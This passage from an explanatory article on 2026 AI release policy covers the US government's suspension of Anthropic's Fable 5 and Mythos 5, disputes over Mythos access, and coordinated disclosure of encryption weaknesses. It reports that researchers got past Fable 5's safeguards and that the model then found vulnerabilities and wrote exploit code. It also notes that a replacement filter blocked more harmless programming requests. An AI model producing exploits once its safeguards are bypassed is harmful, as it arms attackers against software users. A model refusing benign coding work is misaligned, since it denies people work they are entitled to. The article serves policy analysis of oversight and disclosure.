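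Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports close coordination with governments and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that slowing the research itself would be a mistake. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, rivals elsewhere can continue, and defenders will be the last to learn which systems are weak. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her being impartial.

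Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, which VandeHei gives as a reason for a pause and Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer. A rival might copy in days a discovery that would have taken it years to make, so continuing the research could help an attacker even if a pause would not stop others from making the same discovery independently. The choice depends partly on how well the companies protect their findings. Better security would reduce the risk of theft while still letting defenders learn about other weaknesses, and a pause would not protect findings the companies already have.

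### The White House and wider access to Mythos

The US government had already tried to influence who could use AI models with strong hacking abilities. In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to reports by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed official. The White House's reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing additional users with the government.

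Either the objection did not last or Anthropic overcame it. After several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, adding roughly twice as many organisations as it had reportedly proposed.

The same day, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed agencies to create a framework for coordinating the release of the most capable models. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. The government can have access to a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

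The length of this period matters because rival developers keep working while the government tests. If an open-weight model of similar ability is five months away, a 30-day wait uses up about a fifth of the time other defenders have to prepare, and a 90-day wait would have used up three-fifths.

### The June order to suspend two models

Ten days after the executive order, the government used compulsory powers. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

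On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that the Commerce Department sent it in a letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

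Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

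Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from attackers. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted the order lifted, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check its claim.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders whom Anthropic had approved to use it. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed the model's release to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

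By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how these changes dealt with access by foreign nationals, which was what the order had restricted.

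Officials will face similar decisions again, because no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale to rate how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. A scale like this would give a government better grounds for suspending a model than the existence of a bypass alone, though someone other than the developer should assign the scores.

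### Who should decide

In June, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, Axios reported. In September, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

| Case in 2026 | Who held it back | What happened |
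|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview | White House objected | Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by order | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Approved customers got it first |
| HAWK and weakened AES | Nobody | Anthropic published the findings |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI | Trusted testers got them first |
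| Weaknesses in current encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | Algorithms and methods still secret |

Developers know their models best and can restrict them before anyone outside uses them. But a developer loses sales when it delays a release, and it cannot make its competitors wait. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public in 2026, which gave them reasons both to appear careful and to release quickly.

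A government can impose the same rule on every company within its reach, and it may know from its spies what adversaries can already do. It also has its own interests. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so it could benefit from a weakness in other countries' encryption until someone fixes it. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei thinks the government handled the encryption findings sensibly. Even so, companies and defenders cannot challenge a decision if they do not know the reasons for it.

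Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would have helped in June, when the company received an order without a detailed explanation. Some evidence would still have to stay secret, so a court or an independent panel with security clearance would need to review it.

When findings are published openly, neither side controls the facts. Independent experts can find mistakes, and people who must pay for new encryption can see why they need it. These are strong reasons to publish findings like the HAWK attack, which put no working system at risk. They are much weaker when defenders need years to replace what is broken, because attackers could start using the published method immediately.

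Coordinated disclosure normally resolves this conflict by setting a publication date, but the joint statement does not give one. Publishing in mid-2027 would suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to change their encryption by then, but could leave some of Britain's most important systems exposed for more than three years. Waiting until the end of 2030 would protect those systems only if nobody else discovered or stole the method first.
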